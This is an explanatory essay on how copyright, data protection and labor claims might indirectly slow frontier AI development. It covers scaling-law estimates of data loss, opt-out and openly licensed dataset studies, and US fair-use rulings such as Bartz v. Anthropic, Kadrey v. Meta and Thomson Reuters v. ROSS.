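# Copyright, data protection and labor claims as indirect brakes on frontier AI development

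## How a claim about data or work could slow AI development

Companies train AI systems on very large collections of text, images and other material. Much of this material belongs to someone, and much of it describes identifiable people. The companies also depend on workers who sort the data and rate what the systems produce. Authors, publishers, privacy regulators and workers have brought legal claims over these practices because they want payment, control over their work, privacy or better conditions. Some people who think very capable AI could cause a catastrophe hope these claims will slow the technology down. Others expect the same slowdown and fear it. An *indirect brake* is a legal claim or rule that someone made for another purpose and that may slow AI development as a side effect.

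### Where data and human work enter

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which start out random. Training software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the expected output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

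Frontier scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of experts, names three drivers of progress: compute (the chips and the infrastructure around them), data, and better algorithms. By its estimates, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Developers keep paying for this growth because of *scaling laws*, the observation that each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a fairly predictable gain in performance. These laws describe past results and could break down. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on a larger dataset, so a shortage of data could leave some of that compute underused.

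Developers begin by downloading web pages, books, images and code, or by taking a dataset that somebody else compiled, and then filter and clean the data. Common Crawl, a web archive behind much of the public training data for language models, has no filter for copyright status or personal information, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Another dataset, the Pile, drew on 22 sources, including an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles and a collection of full-length books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers make copies throughout this stage as they download files, move them between storage systems and convert their formats. Major developers also often keep their datasets for later projects, so an order against a dataset could affect models that nobody has trained yet.

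Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that pretraining often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power than other training. Many of a model's sophisticated abilities also come from this stage. A rule that cuts off access to data would therefore affect pretraining most directly.

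Post-training then shapes the pretrained model with human examples, ratings or automatically scored tasks. It needs much less data than pretraining but a lot of human labor, although synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) is reducing that need. Wages, the policies of the platforms that supply workers, and rules on cross-border contracting all affect labeling work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. If that continues, a restriction on web text would affect a smaller share of progress than it would have a few years ago.

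In practice, the stages are not clearly separated. Apple began training one family of models on bulk web text and shifted over several stages to a mixture that included longer, higher-quality and licensed material. Whether a claim applies to a particular model depends on which data the developer used, when, and for what purpose.

The last stage is deployment, when the developer puts the model into products. Copying can also happen here, such as when a chatbot fetches news articles to answer a question, and users type in personal information. A claim at this stage may leave the model unchanged but can still cut revenue, which helps pay for the next training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a projected compute cost of one to ten billion dollars for that run.

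### Copyright, data protection and labor law

Copyright protects original expression, such as the wording of a novel, but not facts or ideas. In the United States, the copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so anyone who copies it without permission infringes unless a defense applies. The usual defense is fair use, which permits some copying and which judges assess using four statutory factors. Authors, artists, news publishers, record companies and image agencies bring infringement claims.

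Data protection law protects the people described in a text, regardless of who owns the text. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data, and people can object to its use or, in some circumstances, demand its deletion. Individuals and privacy groups file complaints, and regulators investigate and can issue orders and fines.

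Labor law protects workers' pay, hours and safety, and their right to organize and bargain collectively. Claimants include data workers who label text and rate outputs, and unions of writers, actors and other employees whose employers might use AI to imitate or replace them.

These protections overlap. A newspaper article can be covered by the publisher's copyright and also contain the personal data of everyone it names, and a license from the publisher does not address those people's data protection rights. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) adds unfair competition and breach of contract, such as ignoring a website's terms of service, to the possible claims. It concludes that the litigation puts at risk "the viability of model development as such." The writer Cory Doctorow disputes that copyright is the right tool. In *Rewriting copyright law to combat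 AI won’t protect creators*, he argues that scraping works and training a language model on them does not infringe copyright, and that a new labor law might help creative workers where copyright would not.

*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI disputes in US federal court opinions, found mostly companies fighting over intellectual property and consumer protection, under statutes that predate AI. Many claims ended early because the plaintiff lacked standing (an injury of the kind a court can hear) or had agreed to arbitration. Large media organizations have pursued both licensing deals and lawsuits, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). A company that sells licenses has no obvious interest in stopping model training altogether.

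### Direct and indirect brakes

A direct brake is a measure adopted to slow or control AI development, such as a cap on compute, a rule requiring developers to get a license before training a large model, or an agreed pause. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued for taking such measures seriously and distinguished three meanings of "slowing down". Progress in general can slow, as it would if funding fell. Effort can move away from the work most likely to end badly. Or developers can halt a category of work until they have strong confidence that it is safe.

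The designer of a direct brake can choose its form and set the limit according to danger. The form of an indirect brake depends on its original purpose. A safety license lets a developer go ahead once it has shown that its system is safe, whereas copyright lets it go ahead once it has paid, however dangerous the system is.

The visual artists who sued the makers of several image generators told the court that they wanted damages and an order against the use of their work without consent, and Fortune (2023) reported that they were not against AI as such. In *Will AI obliterate the rule of law*, Butterick, a lawyer who brings suits of this kind, writes that he is "not opposed to advancements in technology" and objects to violations of the law. People with these aims can settle, and they have no reason to keep obstructing AI development once they have their money or consent rights.

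### Six conditions

The pace of general-purpose AI depends on regulation as well as technology, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) acknowledged before its writers set regulation aside and kept to the technology. For an indirect brake, the path from a legal claim to a safer world has six conditions:

1. The claim succeeds, or poses a credible enough threat that developers change what they do.
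2. The remedy restrains future training and does not merely put a price on past conduct.
3. The restricted input has no close substitute.
4. The rule binds all leading developers.
5. Governments do not lift it.
6. What slows down is the dangerous part of development.

Each added condition makes a slowdown less likely. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). These figures are only illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent, since an order that stops a company from training gives it a strong motive to move the work abroad and to lobby for a new law. The conditions can also be partly met, and a claim that delays only two companies by three months still has some effect. Grace criticizes the habit of treating any regulation that would not obstruct every dangerous project as worthless,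 when real effects vary in size.

Alder Press, an invented publisher, publishes 40,000 history and science books. It learns that a US frontier developer downloaded its whole catalog from a pirate site and trained a model on it. Alder sues for infringement in a US federal court and asks for damages and an order against any further use.

Alder has to prove that it owns the copyrights and that the developer copied original parts of the books, and then defeat the fair use defense. Its suit could also fail over a practical matter, such as where the training took place. The image agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the United Kingdom. Its main claim about training largely fell away because it could not show that the training took place there, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts. Even a doubtful suit might lead the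 developer's lawyers to decide that the books are not worth the risk and take them out of the next dataset.

Legal commentary often goes no further than success in court, which is only the first of the six conditions. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, warns that successful suits by authors and artists "could dramatically hinder AI creation," while noting that most copyright scholars have so far argued for fair use. The suits might have that effect, but much of the uncertainty is about the other five conditions.

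If Alder wins, it will most likely get money, through a judgment or a settlement like the one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached with book authors. The developer Alder sued then pays for the old copies, buys lawful ones or a license, and trains its next model on schedule. To restrain future training, Alder needs an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the terms must cover training. In a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, the two sides agreed to an order that requires the company to maintain safeguards against infringing outputs but does not restrict training.

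Suppose the judge does forbid any training on Alder's books. The developer still has other publishers' histories, older books whose copyright has expired, and whatever it can license or generate. Synthetic data works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In creative writing or strategic planning, training on generated text risks *model collapse*, in which errors compound from one generation of models to the next. Losing one catalog would make little noticeable difference, but the precedent could hurt the developer if every other publisher used it to obtain the same order. Even then, data is only one input. Matthew Barnett argued in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (December 2022) that when a rule blocks one avenue of progress, work on compute and algorithms continues.

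The injunction names one company, but a precedent would put pressure on other developers that train in the United States. It would not bind a laboratory in a country whose courts or legislature took another view. Training might then move abroad, or a developer not covered by the rule might take the lead in capability. Either outcome would be *relocation*. Getty's difficulty in London shows how much the location of the computers can affect a claim.

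If the order still slows the developer, the developer will ask the legislature to change the law. Lawmakers around the world have already proposed or passed laws on AI training, some to remove barriers and some to add restrictions, so they could either undo Alder's victory or write it into statute. Officials seem unsure what such laws would achieve. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examines the UK government's own report on copyright and AI, which left it uncertain whether reform would bring in significant investment. A repeal could also be worse than a return to the old pace, because chips and algorithms go on improving while the restriction lasts, and this unused potential, or *overhang*, could allow a sudden jump when the data becomes available again.

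If Alder's claim succeeded completely, so that no frontier developer anywhere could train on books without permission and no government relaxed the rule, models might write worse prose and know less history. They might or might not also be slower to learn how to break into computer networks or carry out AI research, which are closer to what people have in mind when they speak of catastrophe. Barnett worried that arbitrary limits on data could also deprive researchers of material they need for *alignment*, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. A commenter on his essay replied that any strong restriction would clearly slow capabilities first, and that the harm to alignment is more speculative.

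### Three rival answers

People who ask what such claims do to catastrophic risk have reached three different answers.

Some argue that companies are scaling up their models much faster than researchers are learning to control them, so claims that restrict scaling give the researchers time. *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a funding appeal on the charitable platform Manifund, makes this case, as did several proposals on internet forums in 2022 and 2023. The argument works only if all six conditions hold at least in part.

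Others hold that the claims shift development to less constrained actors. Grace reports a version of this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who was writing about attempts to slow AI in general. He argued that they would mostly slow the United States and discourage the most careful companies, and that reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. A person who takes this view can accept that Alder wins its case and that the order hurts the defendant, but still object that less careful developers would take the lead.

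The remaining possibility is that the claims only raise costs. Developers would pay settlements and license fees to rightsholders and workers, switch data sources where necessary, and continue at roughly the same speed. The claims could still serve their purpose, since many of the claimants wanted payment in the first place.

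## Whether frontier models need the contested data

An order that forbids training on some text slows a developer only if the developer has no comparably useful data to train on instead. In 2024 OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials," a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. If this is right, copyright holders could slow development a great deal. Much depends on how much text a rule removes. Website owners who opt out of AI crawling remove less than a tenth of a typical web dataset, while a rule against all text without an open license would remove most of it.

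### What a scaling law predicts

Developers count text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; an English token is about 0.8 of a word. During pretraining they track the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, a group at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

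L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since even that model couldn't predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

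Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fit them badly. The DeepMind group had rounded its numbers in print, and its fitting software had stopped too early, as the group later confirmed. The original constants (before rounding) and the refitted ones predict the following rise in loss when a developer removes part of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Meta used for its Llama 3 models:

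| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Rise if 20% goes | Rise if 90% goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.0048 | 0.067 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.0027 | 0.042 |

The 20 percent cut leaves the developer with 12 trillion tokens. If the model stays the same size, only the third term changes, and with the refitted constants it rises from 2085.43/(15 × 10¹²)^0.3658, or about 0.0316, to about 0.0343. For a model with 70 billion parameters, total loss would rise from about 1.930 to 1.933. Because loss is a logarithm, this means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, from about 14.51 to 14.47 percent. The developer could cancel the difference by making the model about 10 percent larger, or 18 percent larger on the original constants.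 Training would still need somewhat less compute than before, because there is less text to process, though the larger model would cost more to run afterwards.

A 90 percent cut is much harder to offset. To do so by size alone, the 70-billion-parameter model would have to grow about eightfold under the refitted constants and nearly a hundredfold under the original ones. The dispute over constants therefore matters a great deal here, though it hardly matters for a small cut.

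These estimates extrapolate a long way, since the DeepMind models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion. The formula is still in wide use, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating such laws, but researchers keep revising it. A refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46, which would reduce the effect of the 20 percent cut to about 0.0015. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that extrapolated more accurately in most of its tests. The effect of the cut differs by a factor of about three across the three sets of constants, but it is small in all of them. A developer can also train on the remaining text more than once. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, cites earlier work in which repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up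 to about four passes.

The bigger weakness is that the formula counts every token the same. It estimates the effect of losing a random fifth of a developer's text, but legal claims don't remove text at random. A claim might remove a fifth that consists mostly of product listings, or one that contains most of the medical journals. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare knowledge. If only one journal describes a dangerous interaction between two drugs, a model trained without that journal will not learn about it, but its average loss will hardly change because so few tokens depend on that fact. Measuring the effect of a particular exclusion requires training models with and without the material.

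### What opt-outs remove

Website owners can publish a file called *robots.txt*, which lists the automated crawlers they don't want on their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, using archived copies of each site from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site as restricted if the site completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI company or a web archive. In mid-2023, restricted sites held about 1 percent of the tokens in the three datasets. By April 2024 they held 5 to 7 percent, and among the largest and best-maintained sites the share was 20 to 33 percent. The restricted share rose fastest among news sites, from 3 percent of their tokens to nearly 45 percent in a year.

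These files are requests that the law does not directly enforce, although the major search engines respect them. Terms of service restricted more, covering 45 percent of the tokens in one of the datasets, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore these terms. In a sample of important sites, owners had barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of the tokens and Meta's from 4.1 percent, so a little-known developer can collect more than a famous one.

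Opt-outs also often come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined an image-and-text dataset built from Common Crawl and found 353,000 robots.txt files that now name Common Crawl's crawler. Because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the owners probably withdrew consent after it had copied their pages.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured what a developer loses by respecting websites' opt-outs from AI crawling. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues made a second version of FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web text, without the sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8, a meaningless difference.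 When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4 percent of the text, the average was 42.6.

News seems replaceable partly because so much of it exists in copies. In the full dataset, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with text from the New York Times website. In the filtered version, 0.267 percent still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. A publisher that opts out on its own website therefore keeps only some of its text out of the dataset.

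The filtered model was worse with facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. The gap was clearest in medicine. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and gave it 100 billion more, with or without the opted-out medical sites. With the medical sites, its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on health and science claims. The biomedical research score did not improve in a much shorter version of the experiment, so the effect of missing expert text may appear only after long training.

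That possibility makes the main result less reassuring for frontier developers. Both small models scored 32 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects where guessing gets about 25 percent. They had acquired so little expertise that comparing them reveals little about how much was lost. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

Opt-outs have not prevented training at a larger scale, though. In September 2025 a Swiss research project released Apertus, two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on their successors, the project also applied current opt-outs to old crawls and used only permissively licensed sources. Such a license can cover a dataset as a collection without covering each document in it, so it does not always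 mean that every author agreed.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

OpenAI's sentence about copyrighted materials conflates copyrighted text with text that developers have no permission to use. Copyright covers nearly all recent writing, including Wikipedia articles and open-source programs whose authors have given everyone permission to reuse them. A developer that avoids all copyrighted text has very little left, as OpenAI said, but it has much more if it excludes only the text it lacks permission to use. The only alternative OpenAI described to the committee was public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago.

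To test the more generous alternative, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, all of it either in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The 30 sources include research papers, government documents, court decisions, old books, program code and transcripts of more than a million videos. They left out text written by language models because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed.

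They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on a filtered version of this collection, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat older models of the same size and training compute, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed sources contain few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports. The owners of such writing seldom attach a license to it, and they are not the ones suing AI developers.

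Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most of the tests. Kandpal and colleagues rightly call this an unfair comparison, since Qwen3 was trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. But a frontier developer would struggle to match that number with Comma's sources. To reach even 2 trillion tokens, the Comma team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, well past the point where repeated text is almost as useful as new text.

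Later collections have added more variety than volume. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of about 520 billion permissively licensed tokens, including 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training collection contains. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of German. Common Corpus, a multilingual collection, has about 2 trillion tokens according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), which puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion. These collections overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. A frontier developer restricted to them would face something like the 90 percent cut.

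For *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of only 211 billion tokens from openly licensed text, government works and many synthetic exercises in reasoning, mathematics and programming. They reported that models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on it for 300 billion tokens, nearly matched models trained on leading unlicensed web datasets. They concluded that a capable model does not require indiscriminate scraping.

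*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared the same datasets on 11 tests and found that MixtureVitae caught up with FineWeb-Edu almost entirely because of two tests that favor training on text resembling exercises and instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59. Some of MixtureVitae's synthetic text also came from openly licensed models that may have been trained on unlicensed text, a legal uncertainty that Kandpal and colleagues chose to avoid.

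Developers can train respectable small models without unlicensed text, and OpenAI dismissed the alternatives too quickly. But none of these projects has trained anything close to a leading model, so they have not refuted OpenAI's claim about leading models.

### How soon human text runs out

Even if every claimant loses, developers have a reason to look for substitutes, because training runs may use up the supply of public human text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much of this text exists and when training runs will have used it all. The 2024 revision put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, it estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

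Much of this text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model, and that training on the usable part repeatedly can make it worth up to five times as much text. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) used the same figure a year later. With training sets growing about 2.4-fold a year, Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest runs to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, and about a year earlier if developers train models on much more text than their size calls for.

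The estimate does not consider whether developers may lawfully use the text. At the same growth rate, a rule that closed off a fifth of the stock would bring the date forward by about three months, losing half would do so by about ten months, and losing 90 percent by a little over two and a half years. With demand growing exponentially at this rate, even a large legal victory would change the date less than one might expect. The loss of data would still hurt developers that have no substitute ready by then.

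### Substitutes for scraped text

A developer that took books from a pirate site can buy the same books and scan them. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* recounts that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Under a ruling like this, bought copies can fully replace pirated ones because the text is identical. Buying copies does not help where the law forbids the training itself.

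Books are also a smaller part of the supply than their prominence in the lawsuits suggests. If Alder Press's 40,000 titles average 100,000 words, they contain about 5 billion tokens, or one three-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set. A million such books would make up less than 1 percent. Developers presumably want books for their careful prose and long arguments, which they cannot easily get from ordinary web pages.

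*Licensed archives.* News and scientific publishers hold much of the data that the opt-outs remove, and some will sell access. UK collecting societies are developing a collective license for AI training. The medical experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that a developer can pretrain on freely available text and add a valuable archive near the end. It could then buy only the few collections that make a measurable difference. Publishers of specialist research therefore have more bargaining power than newspapers, and mostly use it to negotiate price.

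*User data.* Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging services together hold a similar amount. Using all of this data would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. The researchers expect it to be of lower quality than the open web, and no single company controls all of it. Training on private messages would also be a grave violation of privacy, so a developer that used them to avoid copyright claims would run into data protection law.

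Hiring people to write new text is possible but expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Hiring writers therefore makes sense for small amounts of expert material but not for bulk pretraining.

Models can generate enough synthetic data. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But model output tends to be less linguistically diverse than human writing, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* argues that it therefore cannot replace human text on its own. Mixing it with human text reduces the problem. MixtureVitae did best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

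Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks is a form of post-training in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The developer needs problems and a reliable checker, but not written solutions. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned this way by playing against itself. Language models can learn similarly from math problems with known answers or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model generates the attempts itself, so no publisher owns them. The method is much harder to apply to a biography or a legal opinion, because software cannot reliably tell a good one from a bad one.

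The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift toward post-training, but outsiders cannot easily measure how far leading developers have moved toward these last two substitutes. OpenAI and Google did not even disclose the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The open projects publish more. The Apertus team post-trained its new models on pairs of better and worse answers, including "online" pairs generated by the model being trained. But it also continued pretraining with roughly 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. In that project, at least, the team used the newer methods in addition to large-scale data collection.

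Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has already learned. If a model never produces a correct attempt, the checker has nothing to reward, and language models learn to make reasonable attempts mainly from human text. A developer that has already pretrained on contested material can keep building on that model, or use it to write training data for the next one, without downloading more books. An order that covers only future copying would therefore leave the developer with most of the benefit. A newcomer without such a model would have to train on openly licensed text, pay for a license, or build on weights that someone else has published.

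## What US courts have decided about training on copyrighted works

Buying books instead of pirating them helps a developer only if training on them is lawful. US courts have ruled against one developer over its library of pirated books and against another over training a legal search tool. Two trial judges have found that training a *generative* model, one that produces new text or images, was fair use, but no federal appeals court has decided the question.

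### The four factors

Fair use is a defense, so the developer has to prove it. Judges often decide it by *summary judgment*, which they can grant before trial when the important facts are not in dispute. They weigh four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the user copied
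4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The purpose of the use and its effect on the market decide most cases. On the first factor, a developer tries to show that its use was *transformative*, meaning that the copying served a new purpose or gave the work a new character. The nature of the work also matters, because copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual summary. AI developers copy entire works, which can count against them but does not rule out fair use. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that showed users only snippets.

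A developer copies each book at several stages. The Supreme Court held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A court can therefore find that training on a book is fair use even if downloading it was not.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic got its books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from three pirate collections. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who asked major publishers about licenses and then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. It planned to keep all of these files permanently, including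 books it would never train on.

Three authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each use of the books separately. He held that training on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative." The models learned statistical relationships between fragments of words, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their work. Alsup ruled this way even though he assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones.

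Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that it had needed the copies for training. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Alsup answered that the company had not put any full pirated text directly into training and had never used some of the copies for training. Anthropic also relied on older cases in which companies copied video games to learn how to make compatible products. Alsup found those cases different because the companies had bought the games first.

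Judge Alsup went further in a passage reproduced in *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He called piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing," even if a company immediately uses the copy for a transformative purpose and then discards it. But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so it is still unclear whether a developer may download a pirated book, train on it and delete it.

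Alsup also found that Anthropic could have trained its models without such books, or without any books at all. Anthropic used books because they were the cheapest way to teach a model to write well. Without them, it would have had to spend more on writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and computing, though Alsup did not estimate how much more.

Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, so an appeals court is unlikely to review what Alsup said about training.

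### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He also found the training "highly transformative," according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). But he had told the lawyers at a hearing that his decision would depend on the effect on the market for the authors' books.

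Chhabria was worried about *market dilution*. Under this theory, AI output harms authors by flooding their market with competing works, even if it copies none of their work. Suppose thousands of people use Llama to write thrillers and sell them online. Each new thriller may be lawful, since it doesn't have to resemble an existing one, but readers who buy them may buy fewer thrillers by human authors. Chhabria thought that famous writers might be safe but that competition from AI could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*.

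The thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. They had argued, among other things, that Meta deprived them of licensing fees. Chhabria called their arguments "clear losers" (Law360, *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*). Meta won because, in his words, the authors had "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). Chhabria admitted that this outcome might be "in significant tension with reality" (Legal Newsline). He expected authors with better evidence to win often.

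MBHB's *Copywrong* points out that Chhabria did not treat pirated copies differently from lawful ones. His theory could therefore hurt developers more than Alsup's ruling on piracy, because a model trained on purchased thrillers can flood the market as easily as one trained on pirated copies. The threat is limited because his warning was *dicta*, meaning that it was not needed to reach the result and does not bind other judges. He also expected developers to pay for books and keep using them.

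### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to license Westlaw's content to train its own search tool. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that when Thomson Reuters refused, ROSS bought question-and-answer memos from another company and trained on those. The writers of the memos had drawn on the headnotes. Lawyers could ask the finished tool a question in ordinary language, and it returned passages from judicial opinions but never headnotes.

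Thomson Reuters won against ROSS in the trial court in 2025. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026. This appears to be the first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. The court treated ROSS's appeal as an ordinary copyright dispute rather than a case about the future of legal technology, according to Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026).

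According to the National Law Review's factor-by-factor account, the court found ROSS's purpose commercial and "minimally transformative, at best," because ROSS had built a tool that did much the same job as Westlaw and was meant to replace it. The nature of the headnotes favored ROSS, since they were published and mostly factual. The amount copied counted against ROSS, which had taken whole headnotes although the judicial opinions themselves were free. (The National Law Review gives the number of headnotes as 25,000, while The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) gives 2,243.) The court also found that the copying threatened the market for Westlaw subscriptions and a growing trade in headnotes as training data.

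ROSS argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step. The court said intermediate copying is justified when a company has no other way to reach something copyright does not protect, such as the code that makes two programs compatible. But it wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," and ROSS could have used the opinions but chose the headnotes because they were easier to work with.

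In footnote 7, the court distinguished ROSS's tool, which could not produce original expression, from the generative AI models in *Bartz* and in the pending litigation against OpenAI. The court did not decide whether training those models is fair use, but the footnote suggests that their developers have a better argument about purpose than ROSS had. They would still have to address what the court said about licensing. The case now returns to the trial court in Delaware for damages and the remaining issues.

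### Whether lost licensing fees count as harm

Suppose Alder Press, the invented publisher, tells a court that a developer's unlicensed training cost it $10 million in fees. The developer needed a license, and so owed those fees, only if the training was not fair use. The circularity objection is that a court assumes what it has been asked to decide if it counts the missing fees as market harm and then rejects fair use because of that harm. Any unpaid use could produce a lost fee, so the market factor would favor the copyright owner in every case.

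Chhabria accepted the circularity argument and held that a market for training licenses was irrelevant. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to exploit it. The Third Circuit counted the market against ROSS. According to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the evidence for a market was that Thomson Reuters used the headnotes to train its own AI products, and the court did not think the absence of licenses to outside companies disproved one. The court did not address circularity.

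A defender of the Third Circuit's approach could reply that a court can look at what buyers already pay instead of assuming the fees. If AI companies regularly buy training licenses for a certain type of work, an owner who loses such a sale loses income that similar owners receive.

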